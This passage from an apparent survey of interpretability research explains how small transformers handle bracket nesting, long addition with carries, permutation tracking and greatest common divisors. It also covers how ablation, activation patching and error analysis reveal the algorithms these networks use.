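To test whether the heads cause the nested behaviour, Li and colleagues flattened the attention patterns, making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with negative-depth detectors on the test strings then rejected fewer of those strings, as expected if those heads support the rule. Models with sign-matching heads on the test strings rejected more, so flattening the attention improved their nesting checks, even though these heads look as if they help with them. Flattening one head at a time had the same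 but weaker effects.

The result depends on how one classifies the heads. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings instead of the test strings, ablation tended to reduce rejections for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings acted as negative-depth detectors on the test strings, so a head's role can change with the input.

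Flattening the attention also lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of 0.5%. A researcher who ran the ablation only on those strings would conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter, although they have large effects on the test strings. The effects on the two kinds of string were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that the models contain backup circuits that work well enough on ordinary strings but are unreliable on the test strings. Ground truth established by ablation on one kind of string may therefore not hold for the other.

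Two models can therefore reject the same share of test strings while one has attention heads that support the nested rule and the other has heads that interfere with it.

The interfering heads are more common in models with weight decay, so they do not seem to be leftovers like the first-symbol circuit. Li and colleagues suggest that they are either side effects of learning the nested rule or heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

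### Predicting the rule without the errors

Even heads that work against the nested rule can help predict whether a model follows it. Li and colleagues tested how well one can identify nested models from ordinary strings alone, without the answers to the test strings. They report the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is chance.

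| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already seen how models with the same training settings behave doesn't need to look inside a new one, just as the settings often revealed which method a sorting network used. Internal evidence becomes useful when the settings are new. Running the model on the test strings is easier and more direct, but only if the analyst has thought to test strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested.

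Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Unlike a yes-or-no verdict on a bracket string, a wrong question shows which auxiliary the model moved.

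In 59 of the 79 models, at least one early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary, and these models tended to give that auxiliary a higher probability on the unfamiliar sentences. Ablating the heads changed the average by less than one percentage point, so attention that works against the rule it accompanies may be specific to the bracket models.

### Changing which rule a model learns

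The choice of training strings can favour one rule over the other, even though the training labels don't. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, re-examined 30 of the models to find out which training strings make each rule harder to learn. All 30 had two or three layers, four heads per layer and the same moderate weight decay.

Their approach relies on a measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Roughly, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify a network's parameters each time one halves the loss that one is willing to tolerate above the minimum. A solution with a low $\lambda$ leaves many parameters free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible networks. If solutions $A$ and $B$ fit $n$ training examples equally well, Bayesian theory gives

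$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n,$$

so the simpler solution is more probable. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet treat the link between them as a hypothesis.

They estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change $\lambda$ for the whole model. They then compared the three models that rejected the most test strings (about 91% each) with the three that rejected the fewest (11%, 0.1% and 0%). Two kinds of string stood out:

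- **Almost nested** strings would be nested without their last two closing brackets, such as `(())()))`. They should raise the complexity of the nested solution.
- **Almost equal** strings have two brackets too many of one kind and spend at least as much of their length below depth zero as above it, such as `))(())`. They should raise the complexity of the equal-count solution.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data gives a model no evidence about which rule is right. But Wang and Murfet changed the outcome by replacing some of the ordinary unbalanced strings with them. They trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

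| Training data | Average share of test strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 models learned the equal-count rule. With more almost equal strings, the results moved towards the nested rule, but less strongly. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to rarity. A set of 100,000 random strings contains about 500 almost nested strings and 3,700 almost equal ones, so extra copies of almost nested strings change the data more. The 49.7% is an average over models, so a typical model need not reject half of the strings.

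The internal measurements only partly matched the prediction. Almost nested strings raised the complexity of the nested models and left the equal-count ones nearly unchanged, as expected. Almost equal strings were expected to make the equal-count models more complex, but complexity fell in all the models, most in the nested ones. The nested rule still gained, but for a different reason than Wang and Murfet had predicted. They suggest that their theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

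The same strings affect the complexity of the two groups of models differently, which supports the view that the groups differ internally as well as in their answers. But the measure covers the whole model, so it can't locate a circuit or show how a nested model checks nesting. The experiment also suggests a problem for error-based diagnosis, because a model's mistakes on the test strings may depend on how many strings like `(())()))` were in its training data, which neither the labels nor the training accuracy would reveal.

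### Bracket errors in language models

In these small classifiers, errors can come from a circuit that the model doesn't need. Larger models can also make errors despite having a circuit that works, as in the CodeLlama-7b example. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models with 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. The models had to close the brackets in short lines of code, such as completing `print(str(str(454` with `)))`. Every model has a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so each problem requires choosing the right token. There were 150 test problems for each number of brackets.

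All the models were at least 99% accurate with one or two brackets. Beyond that, they differed sharply:

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL's errors suggest that it can't count past two. Rai and colleagues tested each attention head and MLP neuron separately, counting it as correct on a problem if, of the four possible tokens, it added the most to the score of the right one. One of the model's 1,200 heads was right at least 70% of the time with one, two and three brackets. It attends mainly to an opening bracket that still needs closing. So the model contains a part that usually gets three brackets right, even though the model's own answers never do.

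Rai and colleagues call a mechanism sound if it works across several of the four bracket counts, and faulty if it is unreliable and adds noise. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on one bracket count, six on two and one on all four. The head that reached it on all four was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96%. Success on one count is weak evidence of a counting mechanism, since a head that always favours `)` would score 100% on one bracket and 0% on the other counts. Most parts of the model raise the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one, and the model's answer depends on the sum of their contributions.

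If the sound parts are present but the others outweigh them, amplifying them should fix the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by how many bracket counts they handled and how reliably they promoted the right token, then multiplied the output of the top ones by between 1.1 and 2. Boosting only five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three brackets from 0% to 100%. Boosting up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on all four counts, except GPT-2 Small, which still failed on four brackets. On HumanEval, a standard test of writing code, boosting 20 heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1% and changed the scores of the other two of the three largest models by less than one percentage point.

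The competing mechanisms can also be redundant. In Pythia-6.9b, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and boosting either set raised the model's accuracy to about 100%. Nobody could have inferred this redundancy from the model's original errors on four brackets.

The experiment's prompts are simpler than real code. Within each bracket count, the problems differ only in a three-digit number, so a head needs to distinguish only four prompt patterns. Rai and colleagues also used the right answers to choose which heads to boost, and they acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. Still, boosting a head only amplifies information the model has already computed, so the repair is strong evidence that the model's failure was not due to a missing mechanism.

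A failed repair is harder to interpret. GPT-2 Small has about as many accurate heads for four brackets as GPT-2 Medium, and their reliability is similar, yet boosting fixed only GPT-2 Medium. Rai and colleagues could not explain why. They also tried the method on arithmetic, where boosting 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy at multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7% but left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition. Before boosting, GPT-2 XL scored 0% on both addition and four closing brackets, but boosting repaired only the brackets. GPT-2 XL may lack a mechanism for addition, or it may have one that this method can't reach, and it would score 0% in either case.

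## Adding long numbers: failures when carries run through many columns

Researchers understand addition much better in small transformers trained only on arithmetic than in models like GPT-2 XL. The hardest sums for these small transformers are those with a carry that passes through several columns. In 44445 + 55555, the units add up to 10 and each remaining column adds up to 9. The carry from the units turns each 9 into a 10, one column after another, so the answer is 100000.

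People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. Most of the networks in this section write the answer from left to right, so they must produce the first digit before the rest. In 44445 + 55555, the first digit of the answer depends on the carry from the units column.

### A one-layer network that looks two columns ahead

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. It saw about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums in training, too few for it to have memorised the answers. It works out each answer digit in a separate stream. For the thousands digit, each head handles one column:

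1. One head adds the two thousands digits and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 7 + 5 gives 2.
2. Another checks whether the hundreds column adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
3. The third checks whether the tens column adds up to 10 or more.

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and the MLP layer gives the right digit for each. If the hundreds column adds up to 10 or more, the thousands digit goes up by one. If it adds up to exactly 9, the thousands digit goes up only if the tens column produces a carry. Ablation supports the first head's role. On sums without carries, ablating it raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez didn't test the 60-way lookup or work out in detail the method for the first two answer digits.

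The method fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns that sum to 9. The network has low loss on 45 + 55 but high loss on 445 + 555. To predict the thousands digit of 445 + 555, it uses the hundreds and tens columns, which both sum to 9, but not the units column, where the carry starts. It can't get the carry from another stream either, because its heads can't read results computed at other positions, a limitation shared by the one-layer bracket classifiers.

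Quirke and Barez found this weakness by forward inference. They analysed what any addition algorithm must do, predicted that sums with carries running through many columns would cause errors, and then confirmed it. Palumbo and colleagues point out that studies of this kind typically check a network's components one at a time, without testing whether small errors build up over a chain of steps.

### Reading the lookahead from a wrong answer

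Suppose a network decides whether to carry into a column by looking at a fixed number of columns to its right, called its lookahead. If it looks at one column, it adds a carry only when that column makes 10 or more by itself. For 44445 + 55555, it would answer 99900, because the carry reaches the tens and goes no further. The fewer 9s in the wrong answer, the further the carry travelled. The table gives the answer predicted for each lookahead, with the leading zeros that these networks write. The table's last column assumes that every digit is equally likely.

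| Columns examined | 44445 + 55555 | 555 + 446 | Random five-digit sums it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 099990 | 0991 | 95% |
| 1 | 099900 | 0901 | 17% |
| 2 | 099000 | 0001 | 1.35% |
| 3 | 090000 | 1001 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 000000 | 1001 | 0.0045% |
| 5 | 100000 | 1001 | 0% |

These answers are calculated from the rules, not produced by a trained network. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports a real error, in which the one-layer network answers 555 + 446 with 0901. This error matches a lookahead of one column, but according to Quirke and Barez, the network looks at two.

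The other evidence favours a two-column rule. A one-column rule would get 45 + 55 wrong, and the network handles such sums well. Quirke and colleagues also found that a one-layer network of this kind failed on 12,621 of a million test sums, or 1.26%. If they drew those sums at random, a two-column rule should fail on about 1.35% of them and a one-column rule on about 17%.

A small change to the two-column account would fit all three observations, though it is a conjecture that nobody has tested on the network. Suppose the network has learned the lookup correctly except for one of the 60 combinations, where a digit's own column sums to 9, the next column to the right sums to 9, and the one after that produces a carry. It would answer 0901 for 555 + 446, get 45 + 55 right, and fail on the same 1.35% of sums. It would also answer 99900 for 44445 + 55555, as the one-column rule does, so that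 sum can't distinguish the two rules. A better test is 145 + 255, where the one-column rule gives 300 and the modified two-column rule gives 400.

The training losses are harder to explain. The largest, 0.046, was on the tens digit, which depends only on the tens and units columns, so a lookahead of one column or more is enough to get it right. The two leading digits had losses below 0.001. The loss on the tens digit may reflect lower confidence in correct answers rather than wrong answers.

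### Two layers and a third label

Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with 5 to 15 digits. One network had a single layer, and the rest had two to four. Twenty-nine failed on fewer than ten of a million test questions. From the accurate networks, they derived an algorithm that gives each column one of three labels: it definitely produces a carry, it definitely doesn't, or it is uncertain because its digits add up to 9. An uncertain column takes the label of the column to its right. In 44445 + 55555, four columns are uncertain and the units column definitely produces a carry, so all five columns produce a carry and the first digit of the answer is 1.

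A second layer makes this possible because it can read the labels the first layer computed at other positions. An automated search found the parts the algorithm requires in all 27 accurate networks that handle addition. In four of them, Quirke and colleagues also used activation patching. Swapping in a value from a sum with a different carry changed the answer digit that depended on it, while control swaps that left the carry unchanged did not.

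Another experiment tested whether a larger network could reuse a verified addition circuit. The weights of an accurate addition network were copied into the larger network, which was then trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one example, the larger network used 42 of the 48 inserted parts for addition, 40 for subtractions with positive answers and 29 for subtractions with negative answers. Accuracy fell when the inserted weights were recopied every 100 steps to preserve them. Networks trained from scratch on both operations shared parts in the same way. One faulty part could therefore cause errors in both operations, which an analyst might mistake for two separate bugs.

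The map of the circuit is incomplete because ablating one part has little effect when other parts do the same job. Keeping only the mapped parts preserved 94% of the original accuracy in a five-digit addition network, but the same test left a six-digit mixed network with only about half its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. Restoring about ten missed parts brought subtraction back to at least 94%.

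Other researchers have found that networks divide addition in a similar way. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer networks in which every position can attend to every other. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The second layer's attention determines which columns receive a carry, and its MLP adds the carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) likewise splits addition into adding a column, detecting a carry, using it and passing it on.

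### Diagnoses made from the errors first

Some researchers have started from the mistakes, with no known mechanism to compare them with. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) examined failures on 20-digit sums, longer than those in training. Almost all the failures involved at least three carries, with at least two in a row. Longer runs of carries made no further difference, and the errors were mostly in the first two digits.

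A one-column rule also needs at least two carries in a row to fail, since a carry must leave one column and pass through the next. But it doesn't fail on every run of carries. In 777 + 777, the digits in each column sum to 14 and produce a carry by themselves, so the rule gets the answer right. A one-column rule would also make mistakes wherever a carry enters a column whose digits sum to 9, not mainly at the front of the number. The errors could instead be concentrated at the front because the length is unfamiliar, and we can't tell which explanation is right by counting carries.

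Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, sorted the sums more carefully in a study of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They proposed that the models look one column ahead and guess when that column makes 9. The two models that write one digit at a time had trouble with sums where a carry passes through a 9, such as 246 + 155, and with sums where the middle column makes 9 and no carry arrives, such as 256 + 142. A fixed one-column rule that always assumes a 9 produces no carry would get the second kind right, so the errors on those sums favour the guessing explanation.

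Baeumel and colleagues' check on overall accuracy is weaker because they miscalculated the prediction. They predicted that the first digit would be right 97.4% of the time, close to most of the results they measured, which ranged from 94.6% to 98.0%. But they treated the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the prediction should be about 95%. Most of the measured results are two or three points above that. The comparison between kinds of sum doesn't depend on this calculation and is better evidence for the rule.

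### No procedure, or too little practice?

Long carry chains are rare because a carry passes through a column only when the column's digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Among 1.8 million random five-digit sums, we would expect about 24,000 with a carry that passes through two or more such columns, and only about 80 with one that passes through four. A network may therefore fail on 44445 + 55555 because it has no procedure for long carries or because it has seen too few of them to learn one, and the same sums go wrong in both cases. Small gaps were rare in the sorting networks' training lists for a similar reason.

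Comparing the wrong answers with the one-column prediction can identify the rule a network uses, but not why the network learned it. If the answers match the prediction, the network probably uses a short lookahead and isn't making random mistakes. But we would also expect a network trained on too few chains to learn a short lookahead, since that rule gives the right answer on nearly all the training sums. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) include a related condition in their conjecture about when transformers handle longer inputs. The training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that gives the right answers in training but fails elsewhere.

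Retraining with more chains is a more direct test, and it didn't reduce the one-layer network's loss. Quirke and Barez had already added extra chains to the training data, and raising their frequency in the follow-up only sped up training. Using four or five heads didn't reduce the loss either, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest design that greatly reduced it had two layers with three heads each. Extra chains may still have mattered for the accurate networks, since Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training data to include more hard cases.

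The mix of sums in the training data can also affect which sums a network gets wrong. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), balancing the data for three-digit addition by number of carries instead of number of digits raised accuracy on sums with three carries from 95.9% to 98.2%, but lowered it on sums with one carry from 98.6% to 97.6%.

Rarity doesn't always cause failure, though. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) started with models trained on sums of up to 10 digits, then trained them on their own answers to longer sums, up to 19 digits. The researchers tested them on chains of up to 20 carries, which were absent from training. Models that wrote the units first remained almost perfectly accurate, while those that wrote the highest digit first fell to 80% on the longest chains. When the units come first, a network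 can work out each carry just before it is needed, so it can handle a long chain by repeating a short step.

Another useful comparison is 44444 + 55555 = 99999, where every column makes 9 and no carry starts. Such sums are even rarer in random data than ones like 44445 + 55555. A network that fails because runs of 9s are unfamiliar should have trouble with both kinds, while one with a fixed short lookahead should get 44444 + 55555 right.

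A researcher with access to a network's internals could use activation patching to look for the carry directly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) did this in a multiplication network with pairs of problems that differed in the carry into one column. When the problems were otherwise closely matched, the digit changed to the one implied by the patched carry in 85% to 95% of cases. If patching in a carry from an easier sum corrected a failing adder's answer, that would suggest that the later parts of the network can use the carry and that the fault lies in computing it.

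### What the answers leave out

Even a correct diagnosis of the lookahead would not have revealed the parallel streams. A child who adds from right to left but never passes on a carry from a column whose two digits add to 9 would answer 99900 for 44445 + 55555, and would match the one-column rule on every other sum too. As with the smaller-from-larger bug in subtraction, the answers can't show the order of the work or whether the digits were worked out in parallel.

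Quirke and Barez learned the order of the calculation from attention patterns and ablations. The heads moved through the columns from left to right, and ablating all the heads at one step usually made only the next answer digit wrong. The accurate two-layer networks differ in which head does which job and in when the resolved carry appears, yet they give almost identical answers.

The order in which a network learns its digits is also a poor guide to its algorithm. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers to add four three-digit numbers. The networks learned the highest answer digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the first digit of any one input number gives some information about the first digit of the sum, while no single input digit predicts a lower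 answer digit. An undertrained network would therefore make most of its mistakes in the low columns, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that it computes from the left.

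## Tracking permutations: an algorithm that computes parity first

In permutation tracking, a network reads a sequence of rearrangements, each made up of one or more swaps, and must report the current order of the objects after every step. It therefore has to pass the whole order from step to step, whereas long addition only requires passing a single carry from column to column.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on this task with three objects and with five. They mainly used Pythia-160M, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on about 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements each. They chose the task because many other problems that involve following a changing situation can be converted into tracking five objects.

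### Parity

Three objects A, B and C have six possible orders. Starting from ABC, one swap leads to BAC, ACB or CBA, and two swaps lead to BCA, CAB or back to ABC. Every further swap moves from one group to the other, so each order has a parity, either even (ABC, BCA, CAB) or odd (BAC, ACB, CBA). A rearrangement is also even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes.

Parity is much easier to track than the order itself. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BCA. Making the same swaps in reverse order turns it into CAB. The results differ, but both are even. A network can therefore find the parity of the final order by counting the odd rearrangements, regardless of when each one happened. A transformer can do this in a few layers, however long the sequence is.

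### Two algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas found that some of their models use an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements in a tree. It relies on the fact that $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$, where $a_0a_1$ means $a_0$ followed by $a_1$. After layer $l$, the vector at position $t$ holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

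The first layer combines rearrangements in pairs, the second combines those results in pairs, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, since $2^7 = 128$. The middle layers hold the net effect of a stretch of the sequence rather than the objects' order after each step.

The other models use a parity-associative algorithm. They compute the parity of the final order in their early layers, then use a tree to compute what Li, Guo and Andreas call the parity complement, meaning whatever else is needed to identify the order. With three objects, parity leaves three possible orders, and the complement determines which one is correct. These models' vectors for the six orders lie at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other. The pairing of even orders with odd ones varied from model to model. This structure was less clear with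 five objects, and Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the models combine complements by a brittle method, perhaps partly memorised.

They also looked for models that apply the rearrangements one at a time and for models that solve the whole task in a fixed number of layers, which is possible in theory with three objects, but found neither.

### Parity-matched patching

To tell the two algorithms apart, Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching. They changed only the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model on the changed sequence. At one layer, they restored the original internal values at every position up to a chosen point and measured how far the answer moved back towards the original answer.

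In the associative algorithm, the number of positions that must be restored doubles with each layer. In a sequence of 16, restoring the first position is enough before the first layer, because the two versions differ only there. After that layer, the second position holds the combined effect of the first two rearrangements, which later layers will read, so both positions must be restored. The number rises to 4, 8 and finally all 16 after the next three layers.

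The parity-associative algorithm gives the same doubling pattern if the two versions end in orders of the same parity, since only the complement has changed. If the final parities differ, the pattern changes, because by about the third to fifth layer the last position has already counted the odd rearrangements, including the first one. Restoring earlier positions after that can bring back the complement but not the parity, so the answer moves only part of the way back. In the purely associative models, the doubling pattern was the same whether or not the final parities matched.

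Other internal evidence supported the same conclusion. A simple classifier could read the parity from early layers of the parity-first models, but in the associative models it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. The parity-first models also had attention heads that favoured odd rearrangements. The strongest did so at about 90% of sequence lengths with three objects and 84% with five, compared with at most 6% for any head in the associative models. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model using an algorithm must show that algorithm's signatures, but showing them doesn't prove that the model uses it.

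### What the errors should look like

A model that has computed only the parity has to guess among half of the orders. With three objects it is right 1 time in 3, compared with 1 in 6 for guessing among all the orders. With five objects there are 120 orders, so it is right 1 time in 60, compared with 1 in 120.

A parity-only model's wrong answers always have the right parity. A blind guesser's sometimes do too. With three objects, two of the five wrong orders have the right parity, and with five objects 59 of the 119 do. But an analyst can tell the two apart much faster from their wrong answers than from their scores. If a blind guesser made ten mistakes with five objects, the chance that all ten had the right parity would be only about 1 in 1,100. In a thousand answers, a blind guesser would get about 8 right and a parity-only model about 17. As with the multiplication network that runs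 on discrete logarithms, the analyst has to know which comparison between wrong and right answers to make.

Li, Guo and Andreas scored answers for the exact order and for parity at different sequence lengths. The models were almost perfect up to roughly the training length, then their accuracy dropped steeply. In the parity-first models, exact accuracy fell at shorter lengths than parity accuracy, so over a range of lengths they gave wrong orders with the right parity. In the associative models, both accuracies fell below 98% at the same length, and these models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Length generalization therefore distinguishes the two kinds of model, as it did for most of the sorting networks. A correct order always has the correct parity, so parity accuracy can never be lower than exact accuracy, and only a clear gap between them is evidence that a model computes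 parity first.

The same gap appeared early in training. The parity-first models learned the parity over the full 100 positions before they learned the order, while the associative models improved on both together. In a separate test, Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five were perfect on both measures after training on 25 rearrangements, and the two kinds of model did not differ until 50. An analyst who tested only short sequences would have had no errors to analyze.

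### What decides the algorithm

Which of the two algorithms a network learns depends mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and little on its size. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-first algorithm if they started from random weights. Changing only the order of the training examples could also change which algorithm a model learned.

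Li, Guo and Andreas could influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-first algorithm, including Pythia models already trained on text, which would otherwise have learned the associative one. Randomly initialised models always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents in which some rearrangements tended to occur together. Training models first to predict random items had no effect on which algorithm they learned.

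In these experiments, Li, Guo and Andreas sorted the models by their accuracy curves after 10,000 training steps, without first patching each one. The labels in this part of the study are therefore themselves diagnoses based on outputs. They are plausible because the curves had matched the internal evidence in the models they examined closely, but the researchers already knew which two algorithms to choose between.

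### How much the answers reveal

Someone who saw only the answers could infer that one kind of model has a separate way of computing parity, but not that both kinds use the tree. A model that applied the rearrangements one by one and counted the odd ones separately would show the same gap between parity accuracy and exact accuracy.

Comparing networks of different depths gives some outside evidence about the tree. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of even rearrangements of five objects, where parity is no help because it never changes. They measured how many rearrangements each network could track while staying at least 90% accurate at every position. Networks with two layers reached about 8, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. A method that applied one rearrangement per layer would have reached 2, 4 and 8,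 so the results rule it out. Going from two layers to four roughly quadrupled the length, as expected if each layer doubles it. Four more layers should then have multiplied it by 16, but the sequences compared were no longer than 128, so this can't be checked.

### A stage or a fallback?

Suppose a model gives the right order up to some length and wrong orders of the right parity beyond it. It may compute parity first for every answer, or it may combine whole rearrangements in a tree and also keep a parity count that affects the answer only when the tree fails, much as a leftover shortcut seemed to take over in some one-layer bracket classifiers. Both accounts predict the same answers at every length, but parity-mismatched patching can distinguish them on sequences that the model gets right. If the parity count contributes to those answers, restoring early positions will recover only part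 of the original answer. If the count is only a fallback, mismatched pairs should give the doubling pattern, as matched pairs do.

Parity-preserving errors also occur in networks that have no full algorithm for the lengths in question. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The networks tracked the exact order for a short stretch at the start. After that, they usually got the parity right and were right about the order no more often than a parity-only guesser would be:

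| Objects | Possible orders | Right by blind guessing | Right if only parity is known | Exact answers among those with the right parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.65–1.66% |

Learning parity did not lead to a full solution, even with more training. After five million updates, a four-object network gave the exact order for only the first nine positions. Later in the sequence, its parity was right 99.67% of the time, but only 8.28% of those answers gave the right order.

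Zhang and Li also shuffled the earlier rearrangements, and the networks' output probabilities hardly changed beyond the exact stretch. This suggests that the networks were counting rearrangements and ignoring their order. Zhang and Li prove that, for three or more rearrangements, a model that ignores order can always recover the parity of the result but nothing finer. We should therefore expect parity-preserving errors from any model that still counts its inputs but has lost track of their order, whichever algorithm it used before. The shuffling test requires only a model's output probabilities, so it is a useful check on whether the model retains anything beyond parity.

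He, Fan and colleagues found a similar mixture among four-layer transformers that tracked five objects. At the final position, 21 of 30 training runs had learned the parity. Those runs were right 1.5% to 2.0% of the time, around the expected 1 in 60, and the others were right 0.7% to 1.0% of the time, around 1 in 120. A hand-written program that counts odd rearrangements and then guesses scored 1.6% to 2.1%, so the scores are no evidence that the runs that learned the parity used a more elaborate method.

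Long sequences also can't distinguish a parity-first model that has run out of layers from a model that computes only parity, because both will get the same score. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, He, Fan and colleagues prove that no fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass can do noticeably better than 1 in 60 on long enough sequences of permutations of five objects.

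Sometimes parity is a step toward a full solution. Zhang and Li trained GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs, on five objects. Three of them at first got only the parity right, then also the location of one object, then the locations of two. Two of the three went on to track the order almost perfectly. An LSTM reached perfect tracking without a parity stage, while all five transformers trained on the same task stayed at parity. At the parity stage, the errors of a GRU and a transformer look alike, so you can't tell from them which network will improve beyond parity.

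### Errors that keep more than parity

An analyst who checks only parity can also miss finer structure. Zhang and Li found a transformer that had learned such structure for four objects. Four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways (AB and CD, AC and BD, AD and BC), and every rearrangement of the objects also rearranges these three splits. The network tracked the splits, which amounts to solving a three-object problem. This divides the 24 orders into six classes of four, and all the orders in a class have the same parity. As long as the network had the right class, its wrong answers would therefore still have the right parity. But it was right 25% of the time, compared with the 8.3% expected from knowing parity alone.

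Zhang and Li's method for reading such classes from wrong answers doesn't assume parity in advance. For every error, they work out which rearrangement separates the predicted order from the true one. They then compare these rearrangements with every family that is closed under combination (156 of them for five objects) and look for one that the errors fill about evenly. The accuracy must also match, so a family of 12 requires a score near 1 in 12. Each rearrangement must be written as $pq^{-1}$, where $p$ is the predicted arrangement and $q$ the true one, because the errors of a network that tracks such classes then all fall in one family, but can scatter over several when written as $q^{-1}p$.

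Zhang and Li checked some of these diagnoses inside the networks. Six recurrent networks trained on even rearrangements of five objects went through a stage in which their errors suggested they were tracking the locations of two objects, which leaves three possible even arrangements. Zhang and Li copied a few components of the internal state from one sequence into another, then continued with the second sequence's remaining inputs. Over the next 50 positions, 90% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the two objects' locations from the first sequence, updated by the new inputs. The errors had correctly indicated what the networks were tracking, but finding where they stored it required access to their internals.

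## Greatest common divisors: rules inferred from wrong answers alone

Zhang and Li drew conclusions from their permutation networks' errors and then checked some of them inside the networks. For networks that compute greatest common divisors, researchers have so far taken only the first step. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40.

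In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to read two numbers between 1 and a million and write their GCD. He presents his method, which uses well-chosen experiments on inputs and outputs to find the algorithm, as an alternative to looking at a network's parameters. In his main experiment, he trained separate networks to read and write numbers in 20 different bases from 2 to 1024. In base 10, the digits of 160 are 1, 6, 0. In base 30, which has a separate symbol for each value from 0 to 29, they are 5, 10, because 160 = 5 × 30 + 10.

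Accuracy on random pairs overstates what these networks have learned. Two random numbers have GCD $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, so a network that always answers 1 is right 61% of the time. Charton therefore used a second test set, with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and counted how many of the 100 GCDs the network got right. The base-10 network was 84.7% accurate on random pairs but got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right.

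### The three rules

Charton tabulated the networks' answers by the true GCD and found three rules:

1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. It is right only when the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base. In base 10, the right answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and these numbers multiplied by 5 or 25. In base 31, they are 1 and 31.
3. For any other GCD, it gives the largest of its right answers that divides the true one. If the GCD is 15, it answers 5 in base 10 and 1 in base 2.

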